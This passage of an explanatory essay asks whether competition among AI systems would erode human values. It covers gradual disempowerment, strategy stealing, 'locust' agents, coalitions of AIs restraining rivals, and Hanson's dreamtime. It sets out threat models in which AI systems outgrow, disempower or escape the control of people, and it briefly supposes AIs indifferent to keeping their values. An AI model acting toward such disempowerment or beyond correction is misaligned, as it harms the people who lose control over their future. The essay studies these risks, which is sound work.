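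Some people regard this as prejudice in favour of humans. Yudkowsky replies that he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't understand. But the wish for a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, and a machine built to make paperclips would have no reason to share it. On his view, people who give up human values in the hope of something more wonderful also give up the standard by which it would be wonderful.

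Recent AI gives some reason to think good values are easier to find than this suggests. A participant in *Dialogue*, an online debate about whether goodness is a natural concept that any capable mind would discover, argues that leading language models grasped what it means to be good somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. If so, engineers may not need to specify every part of human value by hand.

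That answers part of Yudkowsky's case, since a system that understands boredom could avoid the endlessly repeated experience he describes. But understanding a value does not guarantee acting on it. A fraudster, for example, can understand honesty and still deceive people. Understanding would not stop selection either. In the worked example, AIs that spent nothing on human welfare would grow faster even if every AI understood it perfectly.

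### When nobody needs people

Human values could lose their influence even if AI systems never developed goals of their own. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Voting and shopping give people deliberate control. Their labour also gives them power they rarely notice, because no society has ever been able to do without it.

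In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Companies make things people want because people have money to spend, and people have that money largely because companies need workers. If AI does the work, companies can earn more by serving other companies and machines, and the economy can grow while making fewer and fewer products for people.

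Governments depend on people in the same way. They need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare future governments to today's oil states, which can fund themselves without taxing their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. A government that taxed AI companies and policed with machines would depend on its citizens even less.

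Culture has had a similar limit, because an ideology that destroyed all its followers would have nobody left to spread it. If AI systems can write, judge and pass on ideas among themselves, a culture could flourish while harming every human in it.

As a remedy, governments could tax AI and give people the money, but people would then depend for their income on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because protecting people in the economy would now require a government that keeps serving their interests without needing them. Companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying against the tax.

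The result might at first be only relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but control less and less of what happens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which now produce more elaborate art than ever but have little influence over the countries around them. Disempowerment would become absolute if AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford to live.

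None of this requires AI systems to plot against anyone. A manager replaces a slow department with software and a minister buys better surveillance, each for a sensible reason. Competition then removes those who refuse. Unlike the selection argument, this one would hold even if AI systems never copied themselves, because the competition is between companies and between countries.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) denies that people would let this happen so quietly. It objects that such scenarios include many feedback loops that make the danger worse and none that hold it back. In real societies, people notice what is happening, organise, and fight about it. Jedlička expects attempts to resist or redirect AI to produce sudden reversals and splits between countries. Some of the worst disruption might come before the technology arrives, from people's expectations of it.

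This is a good objection to any forecast of smooth decline, and history supports it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but expect AI's economic power to wear it down. Much depends on when people resist. A general strike can paralyse an economy in which most income goes to workers, but would hardly affect one in which machines did nearly everything. People will have more power to set conditions while employers and armies still need them, but the harm may not yet be obvious then.

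### Competing first and spending later

The most direct reply to the selection argument is that good values do not have to slow growth. An AI that cares about people could put everything into growth for now and use the resources it gains for good things once the competition is over. In the worked example, its disadvantage would fall from 5 percent to zero, and systems like it would keep their 99 percent share.

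The idea behind this reply, which Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, is that if ruthless behaviour wins, a patient agent with good values can copy it and use the gains differently. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this assumption in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025). He distinguishes the people or machines that do the work, the values that direct the work, and whatever those values are meant to protect. For example, a security guard may protect someone else's children. Similarly, unconscious machines could do almost all the work in an economy whose owners valued consciousness and used the proceeds to create happy, conscious beings.

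This weakens the case for Bostrom's first dystopia. Concern for consciousness could survive even if competition eliminated conscious workers. But it would help only if someone who has that concern still owned the machines.

Caring for people may also take far fewer resources than the worked example assumes. Feeding and housing eight billion people takes a roughly fixed amount of resources, not a fixed share of a growing economy. If it takes 5 percent of the caring systems' resources in the first generation, and those resources roughly double each generation, that share falls to about 2.5 percent in the second generation and about 0.005 percent after ten doublings. Over all generations, caring for people would reduce these systems' resources by only about 10 percent relative to their rivals', leaving them with almost 99 percent of the total.

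If growth then stopped and the 0.005 percent disadvantage became permanent, they would keep their majority for about 90,000 more generations, or over 1,700 years at one generation a week. The disadvantage would grow if rivals wanted the Earth itself. But most of the solar system's energy and material lies elsewhere, so leaving the Earth alone need not mean giving up much.

However, an agent that plans to use its gains for good later must make sure along the way that its successors still want to. It must test each new version, reject some useful changes and watch for gradual shifts. A rival that doesn't care what its successors want can skip all of this. Carlsmith lists this among the ways strategy stealing could fail, and it is hard to avoid, because an agent that postpones doing good for 200 generations must preserve its intentions through 200 redesigns. If checking slows growth by 5 percent,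 the numbers in the first table apply again.

Moral limits can have the same effect. An agent that won't lie, torture or exploit may lose to one that will. People who care about human bodies also have something fragile to defend, which an enemy can threaten.

Carlsmith thinks the hardest case is what he calls locusts, agents that want only to consume resources and spread as fast as possible. Even a paperclip maximiser, which wants as many paperclips as possible, needs to save material to make them. Locusts could burn most of a galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1 percent sooner. Competitors who wanted to use the galaxy for something else would destroy what they were competing for if they copied that strategy.

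The damage locusts could do depends on whether defence is easier than attack. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk guesses there is about an 80 percent chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, which would let peaceful agents keep whatever they had claimed. Even on this fairly optimistic guess, ignoring locusts entirely would lose about 20 percent of the future's expected value. The guess is rough, because nobody has much evidence about war between stars.

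### Would competition produce familiar values?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, accepts that AI systems would compete but denies that competition would destroy their values. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), he points out that human kindness, love and fairness came from fierce natural selection. A group whose members help one another can defeat a collection of selfish individuals. Anger at cheats protects the group from exploitation, and curiosity helps its members find new opportunities. AI systems that faced similar problems might develop similar traits.

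He also doubts that one ruthless type would take over. Many species of plankton coexist, even though they compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean. When one species becomes common, others benefit from exploiting its weaknesses, so its advantage shrinks. The worked example leaves this out by giving the uncaring systems the same advantage however common they become. If that advantage disappeared once they held half the resources, both types would survive.

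But diversity alone doesn't answer Yudkowsky's worry, since a thousand different kinds of machine could all be unconscious. Millidge therefore sets out the conditions under which competition should produce values like ours. The agents need roughly equal power, so that several together can restrain any one of them. They also need ways to gain from trade, to communicate, and to remember who cheated. And they must be unable to calculate the best action in every case, so that they rely on general rules such as not stealing.

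AI systems might not meet these conditions, for reasons Millidge himself raises. A few could become much more powerful than the rest. If they could read one another's code, they might have no need for trust, and if they could merge, they might have no need for friendship. A very capable AI could also work out exactly when cheating would benefit it, instead of feeling that cheating is wrong.

A commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, a copy of the talk posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI good enough at strategy can decide to cooperate, explore or act angry because doing so is useful, without needing to enjoy play or care about its friends. The commenter wants real friendship to exist in the distant future and would not count a calculated imitation.

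Competition among people produced real affection because feelings were an efficient way for brains like ours to make good decisions. Nobody knows whether the same would be true of much more capable machines. Millidge's argument is a good reason to doubt that competition always destroys values, but it gives little assurance that the values that matter most to us would survive.

### Stopping selection early

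Another reply is that AI systems could control the process themselves by agreeing not to compete in destructive ways. Superhuman AI systems might be much better than people at agreeing to slow a race that none of them wants. They could check one another's code or build a joint successor that served all their goals. They might also see the danger of evolution long before people did.

A coalition doesn't need everyone's consent if it is strong enough to restrain those who refuse. In the worked example, the caring systems could probably restrain the others after 50 generations, when they still hold 88 percent of resources. After 100 generations they hold 37 percent and would need allies, and after 200 they are almost powerless. At one generation a week, the first 50 generations take less than a year.

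The caring systems would also have to want to keep their values. An AI might be kind today but not mind whether its successors are. It would then have no reason to join a coalition, and selection could remove kindness without resistance. Training AI to behave well might not make it want to keep its values.

Any authority that could prevent harmful competition forever would need enormous power. It would have to find every dangerous system everywhere AI had reached and remain stronger than all of them. If its own values were wrong, nobody could correct it, so trying to prevent values from drifting might lock in the wrong ones.

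People also know too little to write the final rules now. Someone who saw an early steam engine in 1712 could not have planned for electricity, nuclear weapons or the internet, and any permanent constitution they wrote would probably have enforced opinions we now find appalling. A safer authority would make as few rules permanent as possible. It might protect people from violence, prevent any group from multiplying without limit, and leave later generations free to change most other things. Even for these few rules, someone would have to decide who counts as a person and how much growth is too much.

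### Hanson's dreamtime

Hanson accepts much of the selection argument as a forecast but disputes that the outcome would be a catastrophe. In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), he argues that our wealth is a temporary exception. If income per person doubled only once a century, a million years of growth would multiply it by about 10^3000, yet our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms, so growth must slow. Unless a strong central authority limits reproduction, groups that have many children will eventually outgrow the economy, and most of our descendants will live near subsistence.

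Hanson calls our time a "dreamtime" because people are rich enough to survive while holding false beliefs and values that don't help them reproduce. He suggests that later generations will behave in ways better suited to their world, as ancient foragers did, and that they will be poor by our standards but "basically happy".

Some people find this horrifying. Hanson replies that values have always changed and that our descendants need not share ours. He argues that preventing the change would take a frightening amount of control and might stop improvements as well as losses. He denies the selection argument's moral premise that a future with different values is worse.

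Yudkowsky, like Hanson, welcomes descendants who are nothing like us, but they disagree about how much of what people value would survive if nobody guided the change. Hanson's reassurance depends on someone being there to be happy. If competition produced the economy without consciousness that Bostrom describes, pointing out that values always change would not answer the objection, because nobody would be left to hold the new values.

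Hanson has since become more worried about cultural change. In *Dreamtime Drift*, written fifteen years after the original essay, he says that he had not thought enough about how hard and painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be, and that he had overlooked how fast culture now changes while selection is weak. Habits can therefore become more harmful for generations before competition corrects them, and many people could suffer during the correction.

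### What farming and industry can tell us

Farming and industry changed people's values, and most people today are glad to live after those changes. In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson argues that recent wealth, health and peace have let people drift back towards the habits and attitudes of foragers, which come more naturally to us than those of farmers. Kulveit and colleagues note that the modern Western belief in individual freedom would have seemed wrong or even incomprehensible to people in many earlier cultures. If such large changes turned out well, perhaps the next one will too.

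But the judges in this case inherited the values that won. If history had gone differently, people would probably approve of whichever values they had grown up with. Their approval would be about equally likely whether the change had been good or bad, so it is very weak evidence that the change was good.

It would be fairer to ask what people who lived before a change would have thought of it if they had understood it. Most parents in farming societies would surely have welcomed a world in which few children die. Many would also have been appalled by how few of their descendants kept their religion or lived near their families. Native Americans who lost their land would have had little reason to call the spread of industrial society progress.

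Bostrom gave two further reasons not to trust the record. Past progress may have been partly luck, and even a real trend can end. The industrial precedent is also a poor test of the selection argument, because wealth has grown faster than population for two centuries. Competition has therefore had less power over how people live, and they have been freer to be kind to strangers and care about animals. The selection argument is about what would happen once that freedom ended. Farming societies, where most people lived near subsistence, are a closer comparison, and they often tolerated slavery and extreme inequality.

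Through both transitions, people still had human brains, with the same capacities for pain, affection and play, which limited how far their values could change. Every society also still needed human workers, which protected people. Horses lost that protection when engines replaced them, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million in 1960. People can vote, organise and fight, as Jedlička would point out, which gives them far better chances than horses had.

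The shifts to farming and industry offer limited comfort if we judge the future by the standards of people alive now, because earlier generations lost things they valued even when their descendants were pleased with the result. The record looks much better by the descendants' standards. But farming and industry could never have produced a future in which no one is conscious, so neither standard helps us assess that possibility.
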